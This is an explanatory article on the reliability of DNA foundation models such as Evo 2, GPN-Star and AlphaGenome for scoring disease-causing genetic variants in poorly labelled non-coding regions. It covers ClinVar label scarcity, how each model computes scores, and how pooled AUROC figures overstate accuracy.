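# How Far to Trust DNA Foundation Models on Genetic Variants That Lack Labelled Data

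## Which genetic variants have no labelled data, and why does that matter?

Genomic foundation models are large machine-learning models that learn from DNA sequence, or from laboratory measurements of what DNA does in cells, and that researchers reuse for many tasks. One task is scoring genetic variants, the places where a person's DNA differs from the reference human sequence. Between them, Evo 2 (from the Arc Institute and partners), GPN-Star (from the University of California, Berkeley) and AlphaGenome (from Google DeepMind) can score almost any small change in the human genome. Clinical geneticists would like to use these scores to help decide whether a variant is pathogenic (disease-causing) or benign (harmless). Researchers usually check whether the scores are reliable by testing the model on variants already classified using other evidence, but large parts of the genome have hardly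 any such variants.

A laboratory sequences the genomes of a child with unexplained developmental delay and of both parents. It finds, in the child alone, one extra letter in a gene that makes no protein. The laboratory has no record of another patient with the same change, and its report lists a "variant of uncertain significance". *Genome region aware CADD thresholds for noncoding variant prioritization* (Tenywa, Lamouche and colleagues, 2025) describes two similar real cases. Both patients had a neurodevelopmental disorder caused by variants in *RNU4-2*, a gene that produces a small RNA. Each had about 80 de novo variants, which neither parent carries, including the single-letter insertion in *RNU4-2* that caused the disorder. Geneticists could recognise it because other researchers had recently linked the gene to disease. A laboratory that found the same insertion a few years earlier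 would have had little reason to classify it as anything but uncertain.

### Where the labels are

Nearly all of a person's variants lie outside protein-coding DNA. *The average individual genome* (Wright, Beaumont and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 900,000 genomes and found that a typical person has 4.3 to 5.3 million variants, of which 0.54% are in protein-coding sequence. Most of the rest are common and probably have no measurable effect. The study also counted about 60 de novo variants per person, of which typically only one is in protein-coding sequence.

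Most labels come from ClinVar, a free public archive to which laboratories and research groups voluntarily submit their classifications. The standard terms are benign, likely benign, uncertain significance, likely pathogenic and pathogenic. For testing a model, a labelled variant is one at either end of this scale. Variants of uncertain significance, in the middle, can have anything from a 10% to a 90% probability of causing disease, according to *Points to consider for the reporting of variants of uncertain significance* (Mighton, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues, 2026), a statement of the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics. Some laboratories therefore split this category into low, middle and high bands.

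Uncertain variants also account for most of ClinVar's growth. According to Wright and colleagues, ClinVar held about 4 million variants in December 2025, of which about 2 million were uncertain and about 300,000 were pathogenic or likely pathogenic. By April 2026 it held 2,257,292 uncertain variants, according to VarSome, a vendor of interpretation software. The average person carries about 50 rare uncertain variants in genes with a known link to disease, compared with one to three variants that ClinVar lists as pathogenic or likely pathogenic, so an uncertain result on a report is weak grounds for alarm. When laboratories reclassify uncertain variants, 75% to 95% move towards benign, according to Mighton and colleagues.

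About 99% of the variants that genome sequencing finds lie outside coding DNA, but such variants make up only a fifth of those ClinVar classifies (589,399 of 2,876,049 in the November 2024 release). Tenywa and colleagues sorted that release by region, and their counts below include the uncertain variants.

| Region | Where it lies | Variants in ClinVar |
|---|---|---|
| Introns | Stretches inside a protein-coding gene that the cell cuts out of the RNA copy | 441,685 |
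| 3′ untranslated region | End of the RNA message, after the protein-coding part | 56,219 |
| Splice sites | Within two letters of a cutting point | 43,327 |
| 5′ untranslated region | Start of the RNA message, before the protein-coding part | 17,822 |
| Introns of non-coding genes | As above, in genes that make RNA but no protein | 15,828 |
| Upstream | The 1,000 letters before a gene, home of its promoter (the switch that starts transcription) | 7,685 |
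| Exons of non-coding genes | The parts that remain in the finished RNA | 4,992 |
| Downstream | The 1,000 letters after a gene | 951 |
| Intergenic | Between genes, where many enhancers (distant switches) lie | 890 |

Splice sites make up only a few letters per intron, yet they contain more than five times as many classified variants as the thousand letters upstream of every gene. The large count for introns doesn't show how many variants are deep in the intron, where a change can create a false splice site, because it combines variants three letters from a splice site with those thousands of letters away. Enhancers have no row of their own, so their variants are counted as intronic or intergenic.

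Pathogenic labels are even scarcer, and without them no one can test how well a model identifies disease-causing variants. The downstream region had five. *Systematic identification of disease-causing promoter and untranslated region variants* (2025), a study of 8,040 undiagnosed people, set its own boundaries for promoters and untranslated regions. Across all genes, it found 123 pathogenic or likely pathogenic variants in these regions, compared with 3,364 benign or likely benign ones. At least eight of the 123 were in one gene, *HBB*, which encodes part of haemoglobin. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Human Genetics* (2025) calls promoter and distant regulatory variants "exceedingly rare in clinical databases", but considers variants in splice sites and untranslated regions common enough for reliable estimates of accuracy. That seems optimistic for untranslated regions, at least for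 estimating a model's accuracy in a particular gene.

ClinVar accepts variants from any part of the genome, but geneticists spent decades looking mainly at coding DNA, and most tests cover little else. Confirming that a non-coding variant causes disease is also hard. According to a table in *From chromatin to proteostasis*, a 2026 review of gene regulation in inherited disease, researchers are often unsure which gene an enhancer controls, and a negative experiment is uninformative if they ran it in a tissue where the enhancer is switched off. A positive experiment isn't enough either, because a variant can measurably change a gene's activity without causing disease, as Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) stress in *Evolving computational paradigms for noncoding variant pathogenicity prediction*.

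A class of variants may cause considerable disease even if few of its members are labelled. Wang and colleagues cite an inherited, progressive hearing loss caused by changes in *miR-96*, a gene for a tiny regulatory RNA, and fragile X syndrome, in which a three-letter repeat expands in a 5′ untranslated region. Specialists established such cases one at a time, and the few well-studied genes are a poor sample of the rest of the class.

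### What a score means without labels

Only about half of patients with rare genetic disorders get a clear molecular diagnosis, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Human Genetics*, which attributes this to uncertainty over which variants are pathogenic. For the rest, a diagnosis could guide treatment and tell parents how likely the condition is to recur in another child. The Broad Institute's *New AI model could speed rare disease diagnosis* describes popEVE, a model that scores changes to proteins. Its developers applied it to around 30,000 undiagnosed patients with severe developmental disorders, and the analysis led to a diagnosis in about a third of cases. Some of the missing diagnoses therefore involve variants in coding DNA, where labels are densest. Nobody knows how many of the others involve variants elsewhere, but families with a whole genome sequence and no diagnosis have good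 reason to want the other 99% of the genome searched too.

DNA language models such as Evo 2 and GPN-Star need no labels to score a variant, so they can score one in an enhancer as easily as one in a well-known cancer gene. They learn by predicting DNA letters from their surroundings, and a variant scores as damaging when the model assigns the changed letter a much lower probability than the original. Researchers call this zero-shot use because the model has seen no labelled examples of the task.

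People still need labels to learn what a model's score means. *Predicting genome-wide functional constraints with GPN-Star* (Ye, Benegas and colleagues, 2026) says that its scores measure evolutionary constraint "rather than general variant pathogenicity". Evolutionary constraint is roughly how strongly natural selection has resisted change at a position. Constraint and disease often go together, but checking how often they do so among enhancer variants requires enhancer variants whose effects are known.

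The most common check is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a model scores a random pathogenic variant higher than a random benign one. Suppose two pathogenic variants score 9 and 5, and three benign ones score 6, 3 and 1. The pathogenic variant scores higher in five of the six pathogenic–benign pairs, all except 5 against 6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

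The AUROC is unreliable when there are few labels. If a class has only five pathogenic variants, each accounts for a fifth of the pairs, so moving one from the top of the ranking to the bottom lowers the AUROC by 0.2. Tenywa and colleagues computed the AUROC by region for CADD, an older and widely used score that combines many kinds of annotation. They got 0.904 at splice sites and 0.886 in introns, but 0.347 upstream of genes, which is worse than guessing. The upstream result is unlikely to be due to chance, given how many benign variants scored above the pathogenic ones. Either CADD misjudges promoters or the few labelled promoter variants are unrepresentative, and there are too few labels to tell which.

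Pooling all the regions into one accuracy figure would hide the problem. Lu, Lin and Brandes (2026) found in *Genomic heterogeneity inflates the performance of variant pathogenicity predictions* that reported accuracies are too high because pathogenic variants are much more common in some genomic contexts than in others. A model can get a good pooled AUROC largely by giving high scores to variants at splice sites and low scores to those in introns, which does little to help a geneticist decide which of two intronic variants is more likely to be pathogenic.

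An AUROC also doesn't show how strongly a particular score suggests that a variant is pathogenic. Multiplying every score in the example by ten would leave the AUROC at 0.83. Calibration uses labelled variants to convert a score into a probability or a strength of evidence. Suppose a laboratory gathers 100 pathogenic and 100 benign variants, and 40 of the pathogenic ones but only 2 of the benign ones score above 8. A score above 8 is then twenty times as common among pathogenic variants, so it multiplies the odds that a new variant is pathogenic by about twenty. If the chance beforehand was one in ten (odds of 1 to 9), the odds become 20 to 9, a chance of about 69%. The variant is still uncertain under the 10%-to-90% definition, but it now deserves a closer look. Clinical rules convert such factors into points.

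With only five pathogenic variants, two scoring above 8 would again give a proportion of 40%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 5% to 85%. The true factor could then be a small fraction of twenty or more than double it, even ignoring any error in the estimate from the benign variants.

Reusing a score threshold calibrated on a better-labelled class of variants is risky because it can exclude variants that cause disease. Geneticists who use CADD on protein-altering variants often take 25 as their cut-off. The insertion that caused the disorder in the *RNU4-2* patients scored 20.8, so that cut-off would have excluded it. Tenywa and colleagues kept the insertion because they had derived a separate threshold, 11.44, for the exons of non-coding genes, which they could do only because ClinVar held enough labelled variants in those exons. They found no threshold they considered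 usable for upstream, downstream and intergenic variants.

### Three ways to be out of distribution

Machine-learning researchers call an input out-of-distribution when it differs from the data used to train, test or calibrate a model. For DNA models, the term covers three problems, and a variant can have one without the others.

An entire class of variants may have no labels, and enhancer variants have almost none. A model may still have been trained on an enhancer's sequence in the human reference genome and on its counterparts in dozens of other species, and its scores for variants in that enhancer may even be excellent. But without labels, a clinician cannot check whether the scores are accurate, and training the model on more sequence does not change that.

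A sequence may instead be unlike the DNA used in pretraining, the initial training stage, which uses no labels. Single-letter changes rarely cause this problem, because the surrounding DNA is ordinary human sequence. Evo 2 was not trained on human genetic variation, according to Goodfire's *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions*, but researchers still use it on human variants. Insertions and deletions are harder for some designs. GPN-Star uses an alignment of the human genome with those of other species, and Ye and colleagues say that this fixed alignment makes it less suitable for insertions and deletions. The inserted letter in *RNU4-2* would therefore be difficult for GPN-Star even if ClinVar had many more labels.

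The tests also leave out some genes, disease mechanisms and ancestries, and this affects even missense variants, which swap one amino acid in a protein for another. Most benchmarks rely mainly on missense variants, yet about 86% of those in ClinVar are uncertain, according to the Brotman Baty Institute's *New BBI Study Reveals Need for Gene-Specific Calibration*. The study behind that announcement, *Calibration of variant effect predictors on genome-wide data masks heterogeneous performance*, examined two older missense predictors. About 22% of the uncertain missense variants in the genes it covered had scores in a range where the genome-wide calibration appeared not to fit the gene. Existing models also tend to do worse on variants that give a protein a new or stronger activity than on those that break it, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Human Genetics*.

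Ancestry affects how variants are labelled. Wright and colleagues found that people of European ancestry carry more variants that ClinVar lists as pathogenic, while people of other ancestries carry more that it lists as uncertain. One cause is that a variant common in a poorly sampled population looks rare in the reference data, so laboratories cannot dismiss it as harmless. A good result on ClinVar is therefore weaker evidence that a model will work for patients of African or South Asian ancestry than for patients of European ancestry, even where the variant class is well labelled.

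## How does a DNA model turn a variant into a score?

A variant's score in a laboratory's software may come from any of four calculations. A DNA language model can compare the probabilities of the changed and unchanged sequences, and some language models use other species' genomes to make that comparison. A sequence-to-function model predicts laboratory measurements for both sequences and takes the difference. Developers can also train another model on examples with known answers to turn these models' outputs into a single estimate of harm. Each method can score an enhancer variant that nobody has classified, but the scores mean different things.

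### The probability of a letter

Evo 2 learns by predicting the next letter of a DNA sequence. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained the larger of its two versions on 9.3 trillion letters from bacteria, plants, animals and other organisms (*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*). At each position, the model assigns a probability to each of the four DNA letters, and training adjusts its 40 billion parameters to raise the probability of the correct letter. The developers gave extra weight to DNA in and around genes, and counted a mistake in repetitive DNA as a tenth of a mistake elsewhere. The only human genome in the training data was the reference sequence.

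The simplest score for a single-letter variant is a difference between two logarithms:

score = log P(changed letter) − log P(reference letter)

Suppose the reference letter at a position is A and, given the surrounding DNA, a model assigns a probability of 0.90 to A, 0.06 to G, and 0.02 each to C and T. A change to G scores log 0.06 − log 0.90, which is −2.7 in natural logarithms, because G is fifteen times less probable than A. A change to C scores −3.8. At another position, the model might assign 0.30 to A and 0.25 to G, so the same change from A to G would score only −0.2. A more negative score is supposed to indicate a more damaging change.

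Scoring a variant with Evo 2 takes a longer sum, because the model predicts each letter only from the letters before it. Changing a letter therefore alters its own probability and those of the letters after it. Brixi and colleagues take a window of 8,192 letters around the variant, add up the log probabilities of all the letters in the changed sequence, and subtract the same total for the reference sequence. The terms for the letters before the variant are the same in both totals, so they cancel out. In the example above, the change from A to G contributes −2.7. If the next letter has a probability of 0.80 after A but 0.40 after G, it contributes a further −0.7, and so on to the end of the window. Researchers often repeat the calculation on the opposite DNA strand, which runs in the other direction, and average the two results.

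Adding up a whole window also makes it possible to score insertions and deletions. A deletion has no changed letter to put into the simple formula, but the sequences with and without it each have a total. These totals are comparable only if the sequences are equally long, because every letter has a probability below 1 and so adds a negative number. If a typical letter has a probability of 0.3, it adds −1.2, and deleting ten such letters would raise the total by 12 even if the deletion had no biological effect. Brixi and colleagues keep the length constant by adding DNA at the edges of the window after a deletion and removing some after an insertion. This correction is imperfect, since the letters at the edge may be easier or harder to predict than the ones they replace, but it lets a laboratory score the *RNU4-2* insertion described earlier.

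*New insights into neurodevelopmental disorders by whole genome sequencing of 100 families*, a study from Italy, used almost the same method, with a window of 8,000 letters. But it wrongly describes Evo 2 as a framework that integrates "measures of evolutionary constraint, gene-level intolerance, and variant pathogenicity scores". Evo 2's likelihood score comes from DNA sequence alone, and a clinician who believed the paper's description might assume that the score already reflects known disease variants.

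Brixi and colleagues checked whether Evo 2's likelihoods fall where biologists would expect. The model was trained without any annotation of where genes begin or end. Changes to a start codon, the three letters where a cell begins to make a protein, lowered the likelihood sharply. Within coding DNA, changes to the third letter of a codon, which often leave the protein the same, lowered it less than changes to the first two. Deletions in genes for essential RNAs lowered the likelihood more than deletions between genes.

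Evo 2's developers deliberately excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes from its training data. When they tested the model on proteins from viruses that infect humans, they found no correlation between its likelihoods and the measured effects of mutations. The model still scored every viral mutation, and nothing about the scores would have warned a user that they were uninformative. Human enhancers are a much less extreme case, because the reference genome contains them, but getting a score for an enhancer variant is still no evidence that the score is informative.

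### The same position in other species

Evo 2 has to learn evolutionary patterns from separate genomes. *A DNA language model based on multispecies alignment predicts the effects* (Benegas, Albors and colleagues, 2025) presents GPN-MSA, a model that instead uses a whole-genome alignment of different species. The alignment is a table with a row for each species and a column for each position, arranged so that the letters in a column appear to descend from the same ancestral letter. GPN-MSA takes 128 columns around the variant, hides the human letter at the variant's position, and estimates the probabilities of the four letters there from the rest of those columns. The score is the difference of logarithms given above.

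The developers started with the genomes of 100 vertebrates and removed those of the ten primates closest to humans. If they had kept the chimpanzee, the model could have predicted most human DNA letters by copying the chimpanzee's, and would have learned little about which changes evolution tolerates. They trained mostly on the 5% of the genome that differs least between species. Training took three and a half hours on four graphics processors.

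Because GPN-MSA uses the neighbouring columns as well as the variant's own, it can distinguish between changes that a count of letters in one column cannot. At some positions, for example, all 89 remaining non-human species have the same letter, so a count gives every possible change the same score. GPN-MSA still tends to give more damaging scores to changes that cut a protein short or swap an amino acid than to synonymous changes, which leave the protein's sequence unchanged.

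A GPN-MSA score of 0 means that the changed and reference letters are equally probable, but it does not mark a neutral change. Synonymous changes should mostly be neutral, yet their scores centre on about −3, which makes the changed letter about 20 times less probable than the reference letter. Another cluster of scores, near −1.6, arises because the developers randomly replaced some reference letters in poorly conserved regions during training, so that the model would learn to treat changes there as harmless. Benegas and colleagues advise using the scores only to compare variants with each other, not as calibrated estimates of fitness. For people who want a threshold, they suggest about −7, based on how scores were distributed in several sets of variants. A score of −3 from GPN-MSA is therefore unremarkable, and it can't be compared directly with a −3 from Evo 2.

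Ye and colleagues, from the same group at Berkeley, built GPN-Star by adding a species tree to the alignment. The model pools closely related species into groups and weights each group by its evolutionary distance, so twenty similar monkey species don't count as twenty independent observations. The software documentation, songlab's *GPN-Star*, lists three versions for the human genome, trained on alignments of 100 vertebrates, 447 mammals and 243 primates. Each has 200 million parameters, and the larger Evo 2 has 200 times as many. Training took days on eight processors, compared with months on more than 2,000 for Evo 2.

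GPN-Star can't score anything without an alignment. Laboratories can avoid handling one by looking up the published scores, which cover every possible single-letter change in the human genome but no insertions or deletions.

GPN-Star also corrects for how often mutations happen. A letter may be rare at a position because natural selection removed it, or because the mutation that produces it seldom occurs. To separate the two, Ye and colleagues estimate the effect of mutation from sites that appear to be under no selection (neutral sites) and, in simplified form, subtract it from each variant's score. Suppose two variants both have a raw score of −3. One changes a C to a T just before a G, which is among the most common mutations in human DNA. If changes of that kind average −0.5 at neutral sites, the variant's corrected score is −2.5, which suggests that selection has been removing it. The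 other variant belongs to a rarer kind that averages −2.5 at neutral sites, so its corrected score is only −0.5. Ye and colleagues call the corrected scores "calibrated", but not in the clinical sense, because the correction doesn't convert a score into a probability of disease.

Each of the three versions gives a variant its own score, and the scores can disagree. In the developers' tests, the vertebrate version did best on missense variants and the mammal version did best on disease-causing non-coding variants. Ye and colleagues recommend using data from the specific task to choose a version or decide how to weight all three. Hardly any such data exist for enhancer variants in a clinic, so the choice of version adds uncertainty.

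### Why constraint is not disease

Evo 2, GPN-MSA and GPN-Star all measure evolutionary constraint, which does not always match whether a variant causes disease, because natural selection acts only on how many surviving descendants people leave. A variant that causes dementia at 70 can have almost no effect on how many children its carriers have. Selection may also remove a variant that lowers fertility by a fraction of a percent over thousands of generations, even though its carriers have no diagnosable disease.

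Comparing species can also miss regulatory DNA that evolved only recently, in primates or in humans alone. Such DNA can matter for human disease even though it has no close counterpart in a mouse or a chicken. Benegas and colleagues acknowledge that training on conserved regions may miss these sites. GPN-Star's primate version should help, but Ye and colleagues say that their current models lack the resolution to study selection within human populations.

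Constraint can sometimes identify a disease variant, even in an enhancer. An enhancer called ZRS controls *SHH*, a gene involved in limb development, from about a million letters away. One single-letter change in ZRS is associated with extra fingers or toes, and researchers have confirmed in mice that it alters the gene's activity in the developing limb. GPN-MSA gives this variant an extreme score without training on any human variant data. This is a good sign, but the developers picked the example from variants already known to cause disease, and it doesn't show how many harmless enhancer variants get equally extreme scores.

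In several of their tests, Benegas and colleagues compared disease variants with variants common in the population. They write that how well GPN-MSA can tell harmful rare variants from harmless rare ones across the genome is an open question that needs more labelled data to answer. This is the question that matters in the clinic, because nearly all the de novo variants on a patient's list are rare.

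### Predicting a laboratory measurement

AlphaGenome instead predicts the results of experiments. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that takes in a million letters of DNA and predicts 5,930 "tracks" for the human genome. Each track gives the expected result of one kind of experiment in one tissue or cell type, position by position. One track might show how much RNA liver cells make from each stretch of DNA, and another might show how accessible the DNA is to proteins in a type of white blood cell. Others cover splicing, the chemical marks on the proteins that package DNA, and which parts of a chromosome touch each other.

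AlphaGenome's training had two stages. The developers first trained a set of "teacher" models to predict real measurements from the human and mouse reference genomes. They then trained a single "student" model, which they use to score variants, to reproduce the teachers' predictions, including predictions for sequences with random mutations. Nobody had measured these mutated sequences in a laboratory, so AlphaGenome learned to predict the effect of a single changed letter indirectly, mainly by learning why one region of the reference genome behaves differently from another.

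To score a variant, a user runs the model on the reference sequence and on the sequence with the variant, then compares the predictions. The part of the output to compare depends on the experiment. *Massively parallel characterization and predictive modelling of neuronal regulatory variation* lists some of the recommended settings: the exons of a gene for RNA, the 501 letters centred on the variant for DNA accessibility, and the full length of the gene for splicing. For RNA, the score is the logarithm of the variant prediction divided by the reference prediction. If the predicted amount of RNA falls from 200 units to 100, the score is −1 in base 2.

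The user also has to choose a tissue. *AlphaGenome-enabled analysis of non-coding regulatory variants* examined variants around the gene for the Rh D blood group. It used predictions for a cell line called K562 because the gene is active in those cells. Predictions for a tissue where the gene is inactive would have been of little use. When a child has no diagnosis, the clinician may not know which tissue to choose.

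AlphaGenome's main advantage over a likelihood score is that it predicts the direction of a variant's effect and suggests a mechanism. A likelihood score can indicate only how probable a sequence is. Avsec and colleagues tested AlphaGenome on mutations near *TAL1*, a gene that drives some leukaemias when it is too active. One mutation inserts a short piece of DNA 7,500 letters from the gene. AlphaGenome predicted that the insertion creates a binding site for a protein called MYB, makes the surrounding DNA more accessible and increases the activity of *TAL1*, much as laboratory studies had found.

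Raw differences aren't comparable between tracks, so AlphaGenome also provides quantile scores, which rank a variant's predicted effect against those of common variants. By definition, one in a hundred common variants scores above the 99th percentile, and most of a typical person's four million or more variants are common. Even a healthy person would therefore have roughly 40,000 variants above that threshold on any one track, and more that exceed it on at least one of the 5,930 tracks.

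AlphaGenome's score is a predicted molecular change, and Avsec and colleagues state that such models "do not directly predict phenotypic consequences". People tolerate losing half the output of many genes, but the same loss in other genes causes severe disease. The developers also report that the model is weaker on regulatory elements more than 100,000 letters from their gene and on differences between tissues, and that it gives no estimate of its own certainty. AlphaGenome can score insertions, but its training and testing concentrated on protein-coding genes, so its predictions for the insertion in the non-coding gene *RNU4-2* are less well tested.

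### Learning from known answers

Developers can also train a model on labelled variants to estimate harm directly. Goodfire took this approach when it built the Evo Variant Effect Explorer, or EVEE, with the Mayo Clinic. Evo 2 represents each position in a DNA sequence as a long list of numbers, called an embedding, which encodes what the model has learned about that stretch of DNA. Goodfire left Evo 2 unchanged and trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from these embeddings whether a variant is likely to cause disease.

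The probe uses the differences between the embeddings of the reference and variant sequences. The usual way to summarise a long sequence is to average each feature over all its positions, but an average does not show which features occurred together. Goodfire's method records how features vary together, so it can detect, for instance, when a particular DNA motif sits inside a particular kind of structure. The classifier then turns this summary into a score.

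This score measures how closely a variant resembles those that people have already judged pathogenic. That is closer to what a clinician wants to know than evolutionary constraint is, but the probe also picks up biases in the labels. For instance, it could perform well mainly by recognising splice sites while learning little of use about enhancers.

EVEE also offers a written explanation for each variant. Goodfire trained separate probes to detect known features, such as splice sites and regulatory elements, and measures how much a variant shifts their predictions. A general-purpose language model then writes a paragraph based on these shifts, information about the gene, and the pathogenicity score. Because the score is one of the inputs, a paragraph that agrees with it is not independent evidence. In Goodfire's test, a language model rated the explanations 3.8 out of 5, compared with 2.8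 for explanations written without Evo 2's results. But ClinVar classifies all 154 variants in that test with high confidence. The probes can detect only mechanisms biologists already know. Goodfire says that experts should review the explanations and treat them as hypotheses.

The known answers can also come from laboratory experiments. Brixi and colleagues trained a different classifier on Evo 2's embeddings, using an experiment that measured the effects of 3,893 single-letter changes in the breast cancer gene *BRCA1*. They held back 779 of the changes for testing, but these came from the same gene as the training examples, so they were new to the classifier only in a narrow sense. Three changes are possible at each position, so most of the test variants shared a position with a training variant unless the researchers kept all changes at the same position together when they split the data.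 They also used results on the held-back variants to choose which layer of Evo 2 to take embeddings from, which would tend to make the final test results look slightly too good.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Atlas* (2026) introduced the AlphaGenome Variant Impact (AVI) score, which combines the predictions of AlphaGenome and AlphaMissense, an earlier model for changes to proteins, into a single number for each of the 9 billion possible single-letter changes in the human genome. AVI doesn't cover insertions or deletions. The Atlas splits each score into additive contributions from categories such as splicing, DNA accessibility and conservation between species. A clinician can then see whether a high score comes mostly from a predicted splicing error, which a laboratory could test by examining the patient's RNA. Because conservation contributes to AVI, a high AVI score and a high GPN-Star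 score for the same variant may partly reflect the same information.

It is harder to tell how far AVI depends on labels. Ye and colleagues note that AlphaMissense's developers trained it on how common variants are in human populations, which ClinVar's contributors also consider when they classify variants. In its announcement, Google DeepMind doesn't explain what data it used to weight AVI's components. If it used clinical labels, AVI partly measures resemblance to known pathogenic variants, as EVEE does, and good results on similar variants would be less impressive. Google DeepMind states that AlphaGenome has not been validated for any clinical use.

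### One score for every patient

All of these models take DNA sequence as input, sometimes with an alignment, but no information about the person. The same variant therefore gets the same score in everyone who carries it. For example, damaging variants in *HBB*, the haemoglobin gene, can cause beta thalassaemia. A parent with one copy of such a variant is usually well, while a child who inherits a damaging variant from both parents can need blood transfusions for life. The models score the variant and not the pair of gene copies, so the parent's variant gets the same score in the child.

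A score also doesn't account for penetrance (the share of people with a variant who develop the disease), the patient's age, or whether the symptoms fit the gene. A child with seizures and an adult with a heart condition might both carry a variant that would badly disrupt a gene active in the brain, but it would plausibly explain only the child's seizures. A score also can't reflect that neither parent carried the *RNU4-2* insertion, which was important evidence in that case.

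### What "unseen" means for each score

Developers often say that a model works on variants it has never seen. What that means depends on what went into its training.

| Score | What it learned from | Clinical labels in training | What is new about an unlabelled enhancer variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 likelihood | Genomes of many species, including the human reference | None | The changed letter, though not the surrounding human sequence |
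| GPN-MSA and GPN-Star | Aligned genomes of related species | None | The changed letter; for GPN-MSA often the whole region too, unless it is highly conserved |
| AlphaGenome | Human and mouse reference DNA paired with laboratory measurements | None | The changed letter and its effect, though not the region or its normal measurements |
| EVEE probe | Evo 2's embeddings of labelled variants | Yes | Potentially the whole class of variant |
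| AVI | AlphaGenome, AlphaMissense and conservation | Not stated; AlphaMissense used population frequencies | Depends on how the developers set the weights |

Avsec and colleagues tested AlphaGenome's predictions of ordinary measurements on regions kept out of training. But the student model that scores variants learned from teachers trained on the whole reference genome. It has therefore learned indirectly from the normal activity of almost every enhancer that the experiments covered, and only the variant's effect was absent from its training.

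Labels can also influence a model that never trains on them. Benegas and colleagues compared designs of GPN-MSA partly by how well each one separated pathogenic variants from common ones. Brixi and colleagues kept their reduced weight for repetitive DNA after finding that it improved performance on later tasks. Such choices affect a model far less than training on thousands of labelled variants would, but they favour designs that do well where labels exist.

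The lack of labelled enhancer variants makes a likelihood score hard to check. The EVEE probe is also hard to check, and it must extrapolate as well, applying patterns learned from well-labelled classes to a class that may follow different rules. Extrapolation can work, as Goodfire found when the probe, trained on single-letter changes, also performed well on short insertions and deletions, but that result did not test the probe on enhancer variants.

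## How accurate are the models on clinical databases?

The Evo 2, GPN-Star and EVEE papers all report that their models separate pathogenic variants from harmless ones well, and EVEE's AUROC of 0.997 is close to perfect. But most of the variants used in these tests come from classes that laboratories can already interpret fairly well. Clinical databases hold so few pathogenic variants in promoters and enhancers that a model could misjudge every one of them with almost no effect on its overall accuracy.

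### The headline results

Brixi and colleagues tested Evo 2's likelihood scores on four sets of ClinVar variants. Two sets came from coding DNA (14,319 single-letter variants and 1,236 others, such as insertions and deletions) and two from non-coding DNA (34,761 and 3,894). On the coding single-letter variants, the larger version of Evo 2 came fourth and the smaller one fifth, behind AlphaMissense, GPN-MSA and ESM-1b, a language model for protein sequences. On the other three sets, Evo 2 beat every other model in the comparison. AlphaMissense and GPN-MSA can't score insertions and deletions, so Evo 2 was compared with fewer strong models on those variants.

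Brandes's review, *Artificial Intelligence in Human Genetics*, ranks the models differently, describing GPN-MSA as more accurate and more robust than Evo 2 in both coding and non-coding DNA. The two groups used different test variants, which probably explains much of the disagreement.

The most striking results are from EVEE, a classifier that Goodfire trained on Evo 2's internal representations. Goodfire reports an AUROC of 0.997 on 839,000 single-letter ClinVar variants. The preprint *EVEE* (Pearce et al., 2026) gives the same AUROC for 833,000 variants and states that the classifier uses the smaller version of Evo 2. The classifier reached 0.991 on short insertions and deletions, which were not in its training data.

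An AUROC of 0.997 means that, on average, 0.3% of benign variants score higher than a randomly chosen pathogenic one. If a child has 80 de novo variants, an average of about 0.24 benign variants would score higher than the true cause, so the cause would usually rank at or near the top. Among the four million or more variants in the child's whole genome, about 12,000 would score higher. Both figures assume that the child's variants resemble those in the test, which is doubtful.

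Ye and colleagues, who developed GPN-Star, tested it on non-coding variants from OMIM (Online Mendelian Inheritance in Man), a catalogue of human genes and genetic disorders, and HGMD (the Human Gene Mutation Database), a collection of mutations that cause inherited disease. They used common variants from gnomAD, a large collection of DNA data from the general population, as the harmless group. GPN-Star's mammal version performed best on both databases, ahead of Evo 2, CADD and several conservation scores. AlphaGenome and two older sequence-to-function models did substantially worse than the models based on alignments.

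AlphaGenome's poor result isn't surprising, because it predicts molecular changes, many of which are harmless. The comparison also used the first version of the model. Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues describe its successor in *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states*. The new version is better at predicting effects in particular cell types, so the gap may have narrowed.

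GPN-Star also did best on OMIM's promoter variants, outperforming three models designed specifically for promoters. Its lead over the sequence-to-function models was largest in distal enhancers, which lie far from the genes they control. That lead is a good reason to include GPN-Star when scoring an enhancer variant, but it doesn't show that GPN-Star is usually right, because Ye and colleagues call distal enhancers a major weakness of the sequence-to-function models.

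Ye and colleagues measured accuracy with the AUPRC (area under the precision–recall curve). Precision is the share of flagged variants that are pathogenic, and recall is the share of pathogenic variants that the model flags. The AUPRC is roughly the average precision as the user lowers the threshold for flagging a variant until the model has flagged every pathogenic one. Random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the proportion of pathogenic variants in the test. The same model will therefore have a lower AUPRC on a patient's genome, where perhaps one variant in millions causes the disease, than on a test with one pathogenic variant for every ten harmless ones.

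### How pooling raises the AUROC

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 splice-site variants, of which 900 are pathogenic, and 10,000 deep intronic variants, of which 100 are pathogenic. A crude score gives every splice-site variant a 1 and every deep intronic variant a 0. The test set has 1,000 pathogenic and 10,000 benign variants in total, so the AUROC depends on 10 million pairs of one pathogenic and one benign variant. A tied pair counts as half correct.

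| Pathogenic variant | Benign variant | Number of pairs | Result | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splice site | Deep intronic | 900 × 9,900 = 8,910,000 | Correct | 8,910,000 |
| Splice site | Splice site | 900 × 100 = 90,000 | Tie | 45,000 |
| Deep intronic | Deep intronic | 100 × 9,900 = 990,000 | Tie | 495,000 |
| Deep intronic | Splice site | 100 × 100 = 10,000 | Wrong | 0 |

The total is 9,450,000 correct answers out of 10 million, which is an AUROC of 0.945. Within each class, however, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. A clinician who already knows that a variant is deep in an intron learns nothing from this score, because the chance that the variant is pathogenic stays at 1%.

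Real improvements also barely change the pooled AUROC. If the score ranked the splice-site variants perfectly but still ranked the deep intronic ones at random, the pooled AUROC would rise only to about 0.95.

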